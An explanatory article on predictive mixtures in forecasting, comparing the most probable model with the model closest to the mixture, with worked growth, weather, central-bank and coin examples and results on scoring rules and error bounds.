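# One forecasting model or an average of many: choosing the most probable model or the one closest to the mixture

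## What is a predictive mixture, and what does it mean to replace it with one model?

A predictive mixture is a weighted average of the forecasts that several statistical models make about the same quantity. Forecasters use one when more than one model is plausible and the data do not settle which is right. Many users prefer a single model. A forecaster who has to supply one can choose either the most probable model or the model whose forecasts are closest to the mixture's. These two rules often pick the same model, but when they differ, the choice can matter a good deal.

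The econometrician Wallis traces the averaging of forecast distributions to 1969, when Victor Zarnowitz published averages of the histograms in which American economic statisticians recorded their expectations for inflation and output. Statisticians call the result a finite mixture, and decision theorists call the same formula a linear opinion pool.

### From a set of models to a mixture

The forecaster starts with a model set, a finite list of candidates M₁, …, M_K. In economics the candidates are often regressions that differ only in their explanatory variables. Fernández, Ley and Steel study such sets in *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging*, where k possible variables give 2ᵏ models, so ten variables give 1,024. In weather forecasting the candidates may be runs of one simulation from different starting conditions.

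Each model Mₖ, once fitted to the data D, has a predictive distribution pₖ(y), which gives the probabilities of the future outcomes y under that model. A Bayesian predictive distribution averages over all the parameter values that remain plausible given the data, so it accounts for uncertainty about the parameters, but not for the chance that Mₖ is the wrong model.

That allowance comes from the model weights, and Bayes' rule supplies them. Before seeing the data the forecaster gives each model a prior probability p(Mₖ). The data then enter through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the observed data, averaged over the prior for its parameters θₖ:

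p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θₖ, Mₖ) p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

Multiplying the prior probability by the marginal likelihood, and dividing by the total over all the models, gives the weight:

wₖ = p(D | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Suppose three models start out equally probable and have marginal likelihoods of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.020, gives weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The weights sum to one however well or badly the models fit, so a weight only measures how a model compares with the others on the list. The weights also depend on the priors for the parameters, and Fernández and colleagues note that more data does not remove this sensitivity.

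The predictive mixture is then

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y)

The weights here are posterior model probabilities, so forecasting with p is Bayesian model averaging, which Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues explain in their tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* (1999). The formula is the law of total probability. For example, we find the chance of a recession by multiplying the chance that each model is right by the chance of a recession if it is, then adding the products.

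The mixture averages the models' probabilities, not the outcomes they predict. One can simulate from it by drawing a model at random with probabilities w₁, …, w_K and then drawing an outcome from that model. If one model puts nearly all its probability close to zero growth and another puts nearly all of its probability close to 4 per cent, the simulated outcomes will cluster around zero and 4, with very few near 2.

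### Three models of growth

Take a forecaster with three models of next year's economic growth, which can be low, middle or high.

| | Weight | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mixture | | 0.4775 | 0.3195 | 0.2030 |

The mixture's probability of low growth is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.4775, and the other two entries in the bottom row are calculated the same way. Model A gives low growth a probability of 0.90, Model C leans towards high growth, and Model B spreads its probability more widely than either. None of the three has the same probabilities as the mixture. Replacing the mixture with one model means issuing one of the upper rows instead of the bottom one, or issuing a new row that a single model could produce with different parameter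 values.

We use three models here because the most probable of them may not be the closest to the average. *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty* (Kaplan, 2021) reports an observation by Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen that, under squared error, the more probable of two models is always closer to the average, but this may not hold with more than two. The weighted average of two numbers lies nearer to the one with more weight, but a third model can pull the average away from the most probable one.

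### The variance of a mixture

A mixture is usually more spread out than the models in it, for a reason that a short calculation brings out. Write μₖ and σₖ² for the mean and variance of model k's predictive distribution, and μ = Σ wₖμₖ for the mean of the mixture. Under model k the expected value of y² is σₖ² + μₖ². Under the mixture it is therefore Σ wₖ(σₖ² + μₖ²), and subtracting μ² leaves

Var(y) = Σₖ wₖ σₖ² + Σₖ wₖ (μₖ − μ)²

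The sum on the left is the average variance within the models. The sum on the right is the variance between their means, which measures how much the models disagree.

In the growth example, suppose low, middle and high mean growth of 0, 2 and 4 per cent. The means of A, B and C are then 0.24, 1.80 and 2.90, and their variances are 0.58, 1.96 and 1.39. The mixture has a mean of 1.45 and a variance of 2.42, of which 1.27 is within-model variance and 1.15 is between-model variance. Disagreement among the models therefore accounts for nearly half of the forecaster's uncertainty. Someone who received only model A would see a variance of 0.58, less than a quarter of the total.

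Leaving out the within-model variance is also harmful. Weather forecasters did this for years by treating the spread of their simulations as the whole uncertainty. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, studied five parallel runs of a weather simulation for the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. If the spread of the runs had captured all the uncertainty, the observed temperature would have fallen between the lowest and highest forecasts about two thirds of the time, but it did so only 29 per cent of the time. The researchers then put a normal distribution around each forecast, weighted the five distributions by a fit to the previous 25 days rather than by marginal likelihoods, and averaged them. Intervals from that mixture with a nominal coverage of 66.7 per cent contained 66.9 per cent of the observations and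 were about twice as wide as the range of the five forecasts, roughly as expected from the missing variance.

### The most probable model, the most likely outcome and the average

Someone who asks a forecaster for "the most likely forecast" could mean several things, and people often confuse them.

The modal model is the one with the largest weight, which is A in the growth example. A is a whole predictive distribution, so a user who chooses it still has probabilities for all three outcomes.

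The most likely outcome under the mixture is a single value of y, in this case low growth, with probability 0.4775. Low growth is also the most likely outcome under A, the model with the largest weight. The two outcomes can differ, however, because several models with smaller weights can together make another outcome the most likely under the mixture.

The mean and median of the mixture are also single values, and they too can differ from the most likely outcome. Here the mean is 1.45 per cent, and the median is middle growth because low growth has just under half the probability. So "low", the most likely outcome, and "middle", the median, are both correct one-word summaries of the same mixture.

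In a 48-hour forecast from Raftery and colleagues, for the temperature at Packwood, Washington, in June 2000, the modal model's forecast, the most likely outcome and the mean were far apart. After a correction for past bias, the modal model, the run with the largest weight (0.38), had a forecast of 285.2 kelvin, about 12 °C. One other run, with a weight of 0.08, was close to it. The remaining three lay between 290.8 and 292.4 kelvin and had a combined weight of 0.54, so the mixture had two humps, and the taller one, which marks the most likely outcome, was near 291 kelvin, or 18 °C. The mean works out at 288.4 kelvin, in the dip between the humps and away from every run's forecast. The temperature turned out to be 292.6 kelvin. A single case can't tell us which summary does best in general, and most of the mixtures in that study had only one hump.

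The best single value to forecast depends on the penalty for error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the standard results that the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. He also simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price made without a specified penalty. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and issued its true mean every day, while another always issued 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a higher absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. The price had a skewed distribution whose median was less than half its mean, so the mean was the wrong forecast for minimising absolute error. Issuing the median instead would have reduced the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86.

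People who ask for a forecast seldom specify whether they want the mean, the median or the most likely value. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, tested nearly 4,000 of the answers. They could reject the hypothesis that these were rational forecasts of the mean or of the median, but not of the most likely value. For growth forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff, they could reject the median and the most likely value, but not the mean. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it, but it seems likely that households and central bank economists mean different things by a forecast. The Bank of England's Inflation Report avoided the ambiguity by publishing all three values.

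These numbers, such as 1.45 per cent, are little help to a user who wants one model to run, inspect or explain. To choose that model, the forecaster has to compare whole distributions.

### Scoring a distribution

The usual tool for this is the log score, the logarithm of the probability (or density) that a forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, if growth turns out low, model A scores log 0.90 = −0.11 and the mixture scores log 0.4775 = −0.74. If growth turns out high, A scores log 0.02 = −3.91 and the mixture scores −1.59. Model A thus scores 0.63 higher than the mixture when growth is low and 2.32 lower when it is high. The log score penalises misplaced confidence severely, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

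Higher scores are better under this convention, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work reverses the sign and treats the score as a loss, so it helps to check the direction before comparing published figures.

The log score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the highest expected score only by reporting exactly the distribution they believe. Other scores share this property, including some that take account of how near a forecast came to the outcome. According to Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, the log score differs from these in also being local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Up to rescaling, it is the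 only score that is both local and proper.

Now suppose that outcomes follow the distribution p and someone forecasts with q instead. The expected loss of log score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 implies −KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 0, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. The order of the two distributions matters because KL(p‖q) weights the error at each outcome by that outcome's probability under p, so the divergence is large when q gives far too little probability to outcomes that are fairly common under p.

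When p is the mixture and q is a single model, the divergence is the log score that the forecaster expects to lose by issuing that model instead of the mixture. The forecaster calculates this expectation by treating the mixture as the best available account of what will happen, but the mixture may be wrong.

### The options

The forecaster in the growth example can do one of three things.

- **Keep the mixture.** The user receives (0.4775, 0.3195, 0.2030), and the expected loss relative to the forecaster's own beliefs is zero.
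- **Take the modal model.** The user receives model A, because it has the largest weight. The rule looks only at the weights, and A would still win if its predictions were quite different.
- **Project the mixture onto one model.** The user receives the single model with the smallest KL divergence from the mixture. If the forecaster leaves the models as fitted and picks from the set, the result is the closest member, which in this example is B. If the forecaster may also reset a model's parameters so that its predictions come as near as possible to the mixture's, the result is a refitted projection.

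Vehtari and Ojanen treat choosing a single model as a decision problem whose answer depends on the reward. The most probable model is the best choice if the reward is one for naming the true model and zero for naming any other. If the reward is the log score of the next forecast, the best choice is the model with the smallest divergence from the mixture. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the table above could therefore choose different models, because one wants to identify the true model and the other wants to predict growth.

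## Why do people who use forecasts ask for a single model?

Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the mixture is expected to score better than any single model that differs from it. A user who asks for one model must therefore want something besides accuracy or misunderstand what averaging does. Barbieri and Berger (*Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, 2004) recommend Bayesian model averaging over choosing one model for a single prediction in a known case. They think one model is needed when outside constraints rule out averaging and somebody has to make many future predictions with the same model.

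Some of the reasons people give are constraints of this kind. In other cases, people need only one clear summary of the mixture, which a forecaster can give them without discarding any models.

### Repeated use on a fixed budget

An organisation that issues a forecast every day or every quarter has to run each of its models every time. If it can run only one, it needs a model that predicts well across all future cases. Barbieri and Berger therefore judge each model over a distribution of future inputs, often one that resembles the past data.

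With linear regressions, however, the average takes hardly more computation than a single model. Suppose two equally weighted models predict how far a country's growth will exceed the average. One is 0.2 × schooling + 0.5 × investment, and the other is 0.5 × schooling. Both variables are also measured from their averages. If we count the second model's missing investment coefficient as zero, averaging the coefficients gives 0.35 × schooling + 0.25 × investment. For a country 4 units above average in schooling and 2 in investment, the models predict 1.8 and 2.0 points of extra growth. The averaged equation predicts 1.9, which is the mixture's mean.

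Barbieri and Berger study linear regressions and measure accuracy by squared error, so the best forecast is the mean. Averaging linear regressions gives another linear equation, which takes about as little computation to run as a single model. Computation can therefore hardly be the reason their users must accept one model. The cost of collecting inputs, or the wish for an equation that people can interpret, seems more plausible.

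Large models of the economy offer no such shortcut, and running many of them can take a lot of work. The Bank of England makes its quarterly forecasts with a central model called COMPASS, a collection of other models and a good deal of judgement. The Bank commissioned a review of this process from Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that combining all of these took up much of the staff's energy. Staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand, and they had too little time left to maintain the models. Bernanke recommended more automation, more staff time for maintenance, and replacing or overhauling COMPASS, but he expected the Bank to keep many of the other models. Limited resources are a reason to use a single model only when remedies like these are out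 of reach.

### The cost of collecting every input

The averaged growth equation needs data on investment, even though one of the two models doesn't use it. In general, a mixture needs every variable that any of its models uses, and somebody has to collect, clean and update each one.

COMPASS uses 18 observed variables, while the database that supplies the Bank's models contains several million series. Bernanke found the database's software so out of date that staff needed extra programs and steps to extract a series or draw a chart. The Bank has decided to spend more on data rather than use less of it. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes a new cloud platform for data and a plan to widen the range of evidence that policymakers see.

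The cost of inputs limits which models can go into the mixture, but it leaves a single model only if the affordable inputs support just one. Someone who can pay for only three of ten possible variables, for example, can still average the eight regressions that use no others.

### Tracing a forecast to its causes

Users often want to know why a forecast changed, or why it was wrong. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, describes how Bank staff investigated why they failed to foresee the inflation of 2022. They took their August 2021 forecast, replaced its assumptions about energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and fiscal policy with the actual values, and ran the changes through the models they had used at the time. They did the same for world export prices, and estimated a further effect of those prices from a breakdown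 of consumer prices. Energy and other global factors explained much of the error at its peak.

The staff did this with a set of models, so tracing causes doesn't require a single one. As long as the weights stay fixed, any change moves the mixture's mean by the weighted average of its effects in the individual models. For example, if higher energy prices add 2 percentage points to inflation in a model with a weight of 0.6 and 1 point in a model with a weight of 0.4, they add 1.6 points to the mixture's mean.

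The difficulty comes when the weights change too. If the weights go from wₖ to w′ₖ and the models' means from μₖ to μ′ₖ, the mixture's mean changes by

Σₖ wₖ (μ′ₖ − μₖ) + Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) μ′ₖ

The sum on the left comes from changes in the models' forecasts, and the sum on the right from the reweighting. In the earlier example of low, middle and high growth, moving 0.10 of the weight from Model A to Model C raises mean growth from 1.45 to 1.72 per cent, even if every model's forecast stays the same. The forecaster can explain the rise only by saying that the data now favour Model C, which may not satisfy a user who wanted to hear about exports or interest rates. Still, the user needs a clear account of the two sums, and the forecaster can give one without abandoning the mixture.

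### Why averaged coefficients are hard to interpret

Many users prefer an equation that shows what causes the outcome being forecast. The averaged growth equation has coefficients of 0.35 on schooling and 0.25 on investment, but the schooling coefficient is hard to interpret because it means something different in each of the models averaged.

In the model with both variables, 0.2 is the difference in growth between two countries that differ by one unit of schooling and have the same investment. In the model with schooling alone, 0.5 is the difference between two countries whose investment may also differ. If each extra unit of schooling usually comes with 0.6 units of extra investment, the investment coefficient of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the 0.2, which gives 0.5, so both models can correctly describe the same countries. The averaged coefficient, 0.35, is how far the averaged forecast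 moves when only the schooling figure changes by one unit, and it estimates neither difference between countries.

Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues leave parameter averaging out of their review, *Model averaging in ecology*, because coefficients from different models may not measure the same thing. A regression coefficient, they argue, depends on the structure of its model. Predictions don't have this problem, because every model in the set predicts the same quantity.

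In nonlinear models, averaging the parameters also gives the wrong forecast. Suppose two equally weighted models make the log-odds of a recession −4 + b when a warning indicator is on, with b = 0 in one model and b = 4 in the other. Their log-odds of −4 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 1.8 and 50 per cent, so the mixture's probability is the average, 26 per cent. Averaging b instead gives b = 2, log-odds of −2 and a probability of only 12 per cent. The parameter has the same role in both models, but the results differ because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is not a straight line, so averaging the probabilities is not the same as converting the average log-odds.

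Anyone who wants to interpret coefficients needs a single model, either one from the set or a simple equation fitted to the mixture's predictions. They need it only for interpretation, so they can still use the mixture for forecasting.

### Checking a forecast afterwards

An auditor wants to know how the forecaster arrived at a number and whether somebody else could reproduce it. Bernanke argues that publishing forecasts makes policymakers accountable, because they have to explain their analysis, changes of mind and past errors. The Bank's methods made some of this difficult, because staff built each forecast on the previous one and usually added new judgements to those left over from earlier rounds.

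A forecaster who records the data, models and weights can reproduce a mixture as exactly as a single model, although there is more to check. A single model can also be used to check a forecast from another source, as Taylor does with COMPASS. The Bank's recent forecasts assumed that interest rates would follow a path taken from financial markets, which Taylor considers too high to be a good prediction. Rates that high should have pushed inflation below the 2 per cent target, but the published forecasts had it ending close to 2 per cent. Taylor could reconcile the two in COMPASS only by assuming a series of unexpected boosts to demand, which never came. This is the view of one committee member who thought the assumed rates too restrictive, but the check exposed an assumption that was hard to see in the forecast itself.

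Auditors need a written record of how the forecaster made the forecast. A single model shortens that record and may help to test the result, but the forecast doesn't have to come from that model.

### Telling one coherent story

Taylor argues that households, firms and investors need a central account of the economy to help them interpret news, and that others will supply one if the central bank doesn't. An average of models can be a poor basis for such an account. Suppose one model forecasts that output will fall by 2 per cent in spring and grow by 1 per cent in autumn, and an equally weighted model forecasts the reverse. The average is a fall of half a per cent in both seasons. This long, mild fall is unlikely under either model, since both forecast a short, sharp one.

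For years the Bank published a central forecast that it called the best collective judgement of its nine-member committee. It was a modal forecast, giving the most likely value of inflation or growth. When the committee saw more risk of high inflation than of low, the mean was higher than this value, so anyone who took the central forecast for an average would have expected too little inflation. The trade publication Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* described the outcome as a blend of staff and committee views that possibly nobody believed. In the speech *Central bank communications and uncertainty*, Lombardelli (2025), the deputy governor for monetary policy, conceded that the approach may have squeezed members' views through "a single funnel" and made them look more certain than they were.

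Bernanke advised the Bank to give the central forecast less prominence, publish alternative scenarios beside it, and drop the fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes. The Bank has followed only part of this advice. According to Dhami and colleagues, a majority of the committee now accepts the central projection as a reasonable baseline, and members explain their own views in the minutes. The Bank has kept the fan charts for now, but bases them only on past forecast errors, without adjusting for the committee's view of the risks.

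In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central projection. Taylor warned that people may treat the middle scenario of three as the central projection. The middle scenario, B, combined a more persistent rise in energy prices with modest knock-on effects on wages and prices. Taylor reconstructed the forecast that the Bank's traditional assumptions would have given, and it lay between scenarios A and B. The Bank had restored the central projection by July, and the November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) included one alongside two scenarios, one with higher inflation and one with weaker demand.

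Each coherent story has to come from one model or one set of assumptions, but a forecaster can tell several stories and state how likely each is. The wish for a coherent story is therefore a reason to provide a clear summary rather than a single model.

Readers can mistake a story about the most likely outcome for a central forecast, as happened with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that narrates how AI might take over AI research in 2027. That year was originally the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave even odds of this happening by then. By publication his median was 2028, but 2027 was still his most likely year, as a co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The most likely year can precede the median when the later possibilities stretch far into the future. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031 for human-level AI. AI Futures Project's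 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for treating 2027 as a confident prediction and then comparing it with later median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 made the delay look about a year longer. Lifland still defends the format, saying in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story can be valuable even if it is unlikely to come true.

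### Do people undervalue averages?

Some users may want one model because they think averaging can't improve accuracy. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) tested this belief in four experiments. Across a range of tasks, people often expected the average of two estimates to be no closer to the truth than the two judges are on average.

Two examples show why this is wrong. If the true value is 10 and the estimates are 7 and 15, the judges miss by 3 and 5, or 4 on average, while the average estimate of 11 misses by 1. If the estimates are 12 and 16, the judges again miss by 4 on average, and so does the average estimate of 14. Averaging beats the average judge when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call bracketing, and matches the average judge otherwise. Mixtures have a similar advantage under the log score, since the mixture's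 score is never below the weighted average of the models' scores.

The best judge may still beat the average, so a user who could tell in advance which model would do best would be right to ask for it. But with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the forecaster has little basis for predicting which model that will be.

Larrick and Soll found that the misconception weakened when bracketing was more common or easier to see. A forecaster could try showing doubtful users past cases in which the models missed in opposite directions. It is less clear whether this would change what users do. In an experiment reported on the conference poster *Lay statistics and advice taking* (Fernandez Duque, 2019), 172 online participants guessed people's ages from their faces and revised their guesses after receiving advice. They responded only slightly more to advice from three people than to advice from one, and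 those who understood averaging better were no more sensitive to the difference. Both studies concern people's estimates of single numbers rather than the forecasts of statistical models, but they suggest that some users will still prefer one model after a forecaster has explained the case for the mixture.

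## What does choosing the most probable model achieve?

If one of the models in the set is true and the only goal is to identify it, the most probable model is the best choice. It is also a safe choice for many decisions when it has nearly all the probability. When its probability is low, it may still forecast well, but the probability can't show whether it does.

### Naming the true model

Statisticians use the name zero-one utility for the reward described earlier, which is one for naming the true model and zero for naming any other. Model k is true with probability wₖ, so naming it earns on average

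wₖ × 1 + (1 − wₖ) × 0 = wₖ

The best choice is therefore the model with the largest weight. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, note that this result holds only if the true model is in the set. In the growth example, choosing Model A scores 0.40 on average, so even the best choice is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

Zero-one utility doesn't depend on how similar the models' forecasts are. Choosing B when C is true has a utility of zero, even if both would have led to much the same plans.

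A small change to the reward can make the most probable model the worst choice, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose B and C are similar enough that naming one when the other is true earns half a point. Naming B then earns 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475 on average, naming C earns 0.425, and naming A, the most probable model, still earns 0.40.

### What a large weight guarantees

A large weight does limit how far the modal model's forecasts can be from the mixture's. Write w for the modal model's weight, pₖ for its predictive distribution, and r for the average of all the other models, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Then

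p = w pₖ + (1 − w) r

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For an event E, the equation above implies

p(E) − pₖ(E) = (1 − w) [r(E) − pₖ(E)]

The difference in brackets is between −1 and 1, so the distance is at most 1 − w. If the most probable model has a weight of 0.99, using it instead of the mixture changes no event's probability by more than one percentage point. For Model A, the limit is 0.60, and the actual distance is 0.4225, the gap between A's probability of low growth and the mixture's.

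A similar limit applies to decisions. Suppose every decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1. Let a be the action with the smallest expected loss under the modal model, and b the best action under the mixture. Replacing the mixture with the modal model changes the expected loss of any action by at most 1 − w. At worst, it lowers the expected loss of a by that amount and raises that of b by the same amount, so choosing a instead of b increases the expected loss under the mixture by at most 2(1 − w).

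Splitting the mixture into its two parts gives a limit half as large. Writing L for expected loss, with a subscript for the distribution used to calculate it,

Lₚ(a) − Lₚ(b) = w [Lₖ(a) − Lₖ(b)] + (1 − w) [Lᵣ(a) − Lᵣ(b)]

The bracketed term after w is never positive, because a is the best action under the most probable model. The other bracketed term is at most 1, so the total loss is at most 1 − w.

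For example, suppose a firm loses 1 if it fails to expand before middle or high growth, 0.2 if it expands before low growth, and nothing otherwise. Under Model A, the expected loss is 0.18 from expanding and 0.10 from waiting, so a firm that relies on A waits. Under the mixture, the expected loss is about 0.10 from expanding and 0.52 from waiting. Relying on A therefore raises the firm's expected loss by 0.43, which is within the limit of 0.60 but still most of it.

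The weight also limits one of the two KL divergences between the model and the mixture. The mixture includes w times the modal model, so p(y) ≥ w pₖ(y) for every outcome y. Hence log [pₖ(y) / p(y)] is never more than −log w, and averaging over outcomes that follow pₖ gives

KL(pₖ‖p) ≤ −log w

For Model A the limit is −log 0.40 = 0.92, and the actual divergence is 0.41. This divergence is the log score that a forecaster expects to lose by issuing the mixture when Model A is true, so the limit caps the expected loss for someone who keeps the mixture. Someone who replaces the mixture with the modal model needs a limit on KL(p‖pₖ), which the weight doesn't provide.

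### Outcomes that the modal model rules out

KL(p‖pₖ) can be infinite even when the modal model has 99 per cent of the weight. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example with two coins. One coin is fair and the other always lands tails, and the forecaster starts with equal probabilities for each. After one toss that lands tails, the always-tails coin is the modal model, and it assigns heads a probability of zero. If the coin is fair, the next toss has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, so that model's expected log score is minus infinity.

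More tails raise the weight of the always-tails coin without solving the problem. After seven tails in a row, its weight is 1/(1 + 2⁻⁷), or 0.992. The mixture still gives heads a probability of 0.0039, because the coin may be fair. The total variation distance between the mixture and the modal model is therefore only 0.0039, and their forecasts are interchangeable for most bets. But KL(p‖pₖ) is infinite, because the modal model gives heads a probability of zero.

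The divergence is infinite only if the probability is exactly zero. If the modal model gave heads a chance of one in a million, the divergence would be about 0.03. Regressions with normally distributed errors never rule anything out completely, but some other models do, such as an interest-rate model that cannot produce negative rates. A forecaster can check for such gaps before handing a model over.

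### The coding identity

In information theory, the modal model's weight has an exact interpretation as a message length. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a probability distribution before the sender transmits the data D. They can then build a code in which a message of probability P takes −log₂ P bits, apart from rounding, so more probable messages are shorter.

The sender can name a model and then encode the data with it. This takes

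−log₂ p(Mₖ) − log₂ p(D | Mₖ) bits.

Alternatively, the sender can encode the data with the average of all the models, which takes

−log₂ Σⱼ p(Mⱼ) p(D | Mⱼ) bits.

By Bayes' rule, the two lengths differ by exactly −log₂ wₖ. The most probable model gives the shortest two-part description, which is why Poland and Hutter call forecasting with it a form of minimum description length (MDL).

In the growth example, naming one of three equally probable models takes 1.58 bits. Encoding the data with Model A, whose marginal likelihood was 0.008, takes another 6.97 bits, for a total of 8.55 bits. The mixture takes 7.23 bits, and the difference of 1.32 bits equals −log₂ 0.40.

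The two-part code is longer because it contains a separate description of the same data for every model, and the sender uses only one of these descriptions. A cleverer code could avoid part of this waste because, as Poland and Hutter point out, a receiver who knows which model the sender chose can rule out any data that would have led to a different choice.

Even a model with a weight of 0.01 adds only 6.6 bits to the description, however many observations it covers. The most probable model is therefore hardly worse than the mixture as a summary of past data. Forecasting is harder because the most probable model can change with each new observation.

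### Forecasting one step at a time

Poland and Hutter study a forecaster who predicts a sequence of symbols one at a time. Before each symbol, the forecaster can use either the mixture, with its weights updated on all the symbols seen so far, or the forecast of the model that is currently most probable. The error at each step is the squared difference between the forecast and true probabilities, summed over the possible symbols. They add up the expected errors over the infinite sequence. They assume that the true model is in the set, and their results depend on its prior probability, w₀.

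The mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w₀), and the proven limit for the modal model is 21/w₀. With 1,024 models that start out equally probable, these limits are 6.9 and 21,504. Both are finite, so both forecasts converge on the true probabilities, but the modal model may take far longer.

The limit on the mixture's squared error comes from the inequality used above for KL(pₖ‖p). The mixture gives any whole sequence at least w₀ times the probability that the true model gives it, so its total expected shortfall in log score is at most ln(1/w₀), and the squared error is never larger than this shortfall. The same argument fails for the modal model because the most probable model can change from one day to the next. The forecaster's total score then combines scores from different models, and no single model's weight limits it.

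A more laborious method finds which model would be most probable after each possible next symbol, then compares those models' scores. Its limit is 8/w₀, or 2/w₀ if the forecaster rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. The limit for rescaled forecasts from the currently most probable model is 32/w₀, although rescaling these forecasts matters only if the model's probabilities can sum to less than one. All four limits are proportional to 1/w₀ rather than to its logarithm.

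Poland and Hutter also show that the gap is real. Suppose the symbol is 1 in every period. Out of 1,000 equally probable models, one forecasts this. Each of the other 999 forecasts a permanent change to 0, starting in a different period from 1 to 999. Each of the first 999 periods therefore eliminates only one model. The mixture gives the change a probability of 1/1,000 in period 1, 1/999 in period 2, and so on, for a total squared error of about 1.3. The laborious method, with rescaling, gives the change a probability of 1/2 in each of these periods, for a total error of 499.5.

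The current modal model can do even worse. If the models with earlier changes have very slightly higher prior probability, the modal model is always the one that forecasts a change in the coming period, and it is wrong 999 times in a row. In period 500 its weight is only about 0.2 per cent, so the forecaster could tell that it was probably wrong. A rule that always issues the modal model can't use that information, as the mixture can.

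There is also a limit for decisions with losses between 0 and 1. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows the true model. A forecaster who relies on the current modal model loses at most

2√(2cL/w₀) + 2c/w₀

more than this in total, where c = 21. Since L grows at most in proportion to the number of decisions, its square root grows more slowly, and the extra loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Poland and Hutter consider the direct practical relevance of this result limited, because 1/w₀ can be enormous.

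### When no model has much of the probability

When there are many models, even the most probable one often has a tiny weight. Fernández, Ley and Steel found this in *Model uncertainty in cross-country growth regressions* (2001), which applied Bayesian model averaging to economic growth. Their data cover 72 countries between 1960 and 1992 and include 41 possible explanatory variables, which can be combined into 2.2 trillion different regressions. Ley and Steel repeated the analysis in *Jointness in Bayesian Variable Selection With Applications to Growth Regression* (2006), with almost identical results, and reported how the probability was spread across the models.

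| Number of most probable models | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,606 | 0.50 |
| 25,269 | 0.90 |

The most probable model, which has ten explanatory variables, has about 1 per cent of the probability. Even this is probably too high, because it is calculated only over the models that the computer search visited, and Ley and Steel estimate that those models account for only 70 per cent of the total probability.

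The data were informative, even though this model's weight is so small. Every model started with a probability of one in 2.2 trillion, and the data raised this model's probability by a factor of more than ten billion. It stayed small because so many other models fitted almost as well.

When the most probable model has a weight of 0.01, the guarantees are very weak. Its total variation distance from the mixture could be as large as 0.99, and naming it as the true model would be wrong 99 times in 100. Ghosh (2015), in *Bayesian model selection using the median probability model*, reports that the highest probability models in large model sets often have very small weights and are computationally hard to find.

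Fernández and colleagues infer from the wide spread of probability that averaging is better than choosing any single model, and their tests on held-out data support this. The spread alone would not be enough to show it. The most probable model's distance from the mixture is exactly 1 − w times its distance from the average of the other models, where w is its probability, so the distance is small if the other models make forecasts similar to its own.

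Models with small weights can have a lot in common. In an example from the tutorial *Dynamic Panel BMA*, the most probable model of growth has only 8.9 per cent of the probability, but the models that include population growth together have 99 per cent. Models that share a variable don't necessarily make similar forecasts, so a forecaster has to compare the forecasts too.

### Near-duplicate models

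Probability can be spread thinly because the set contains several versions of nearly the same model. Suppose the forecaster in the growth example finds that Model A has two versions, which use slightly different measures of investment but make practically the same forecasts. If the two versions share A's prior probability equally, each ends up with a weight of 0.20, and Model B, with 0.35, becomes the modal model. The forecaster's beliefs about growth and the mixture stay the same, but the probability of low growth under the modal model drops from 0.90 to 0.30.

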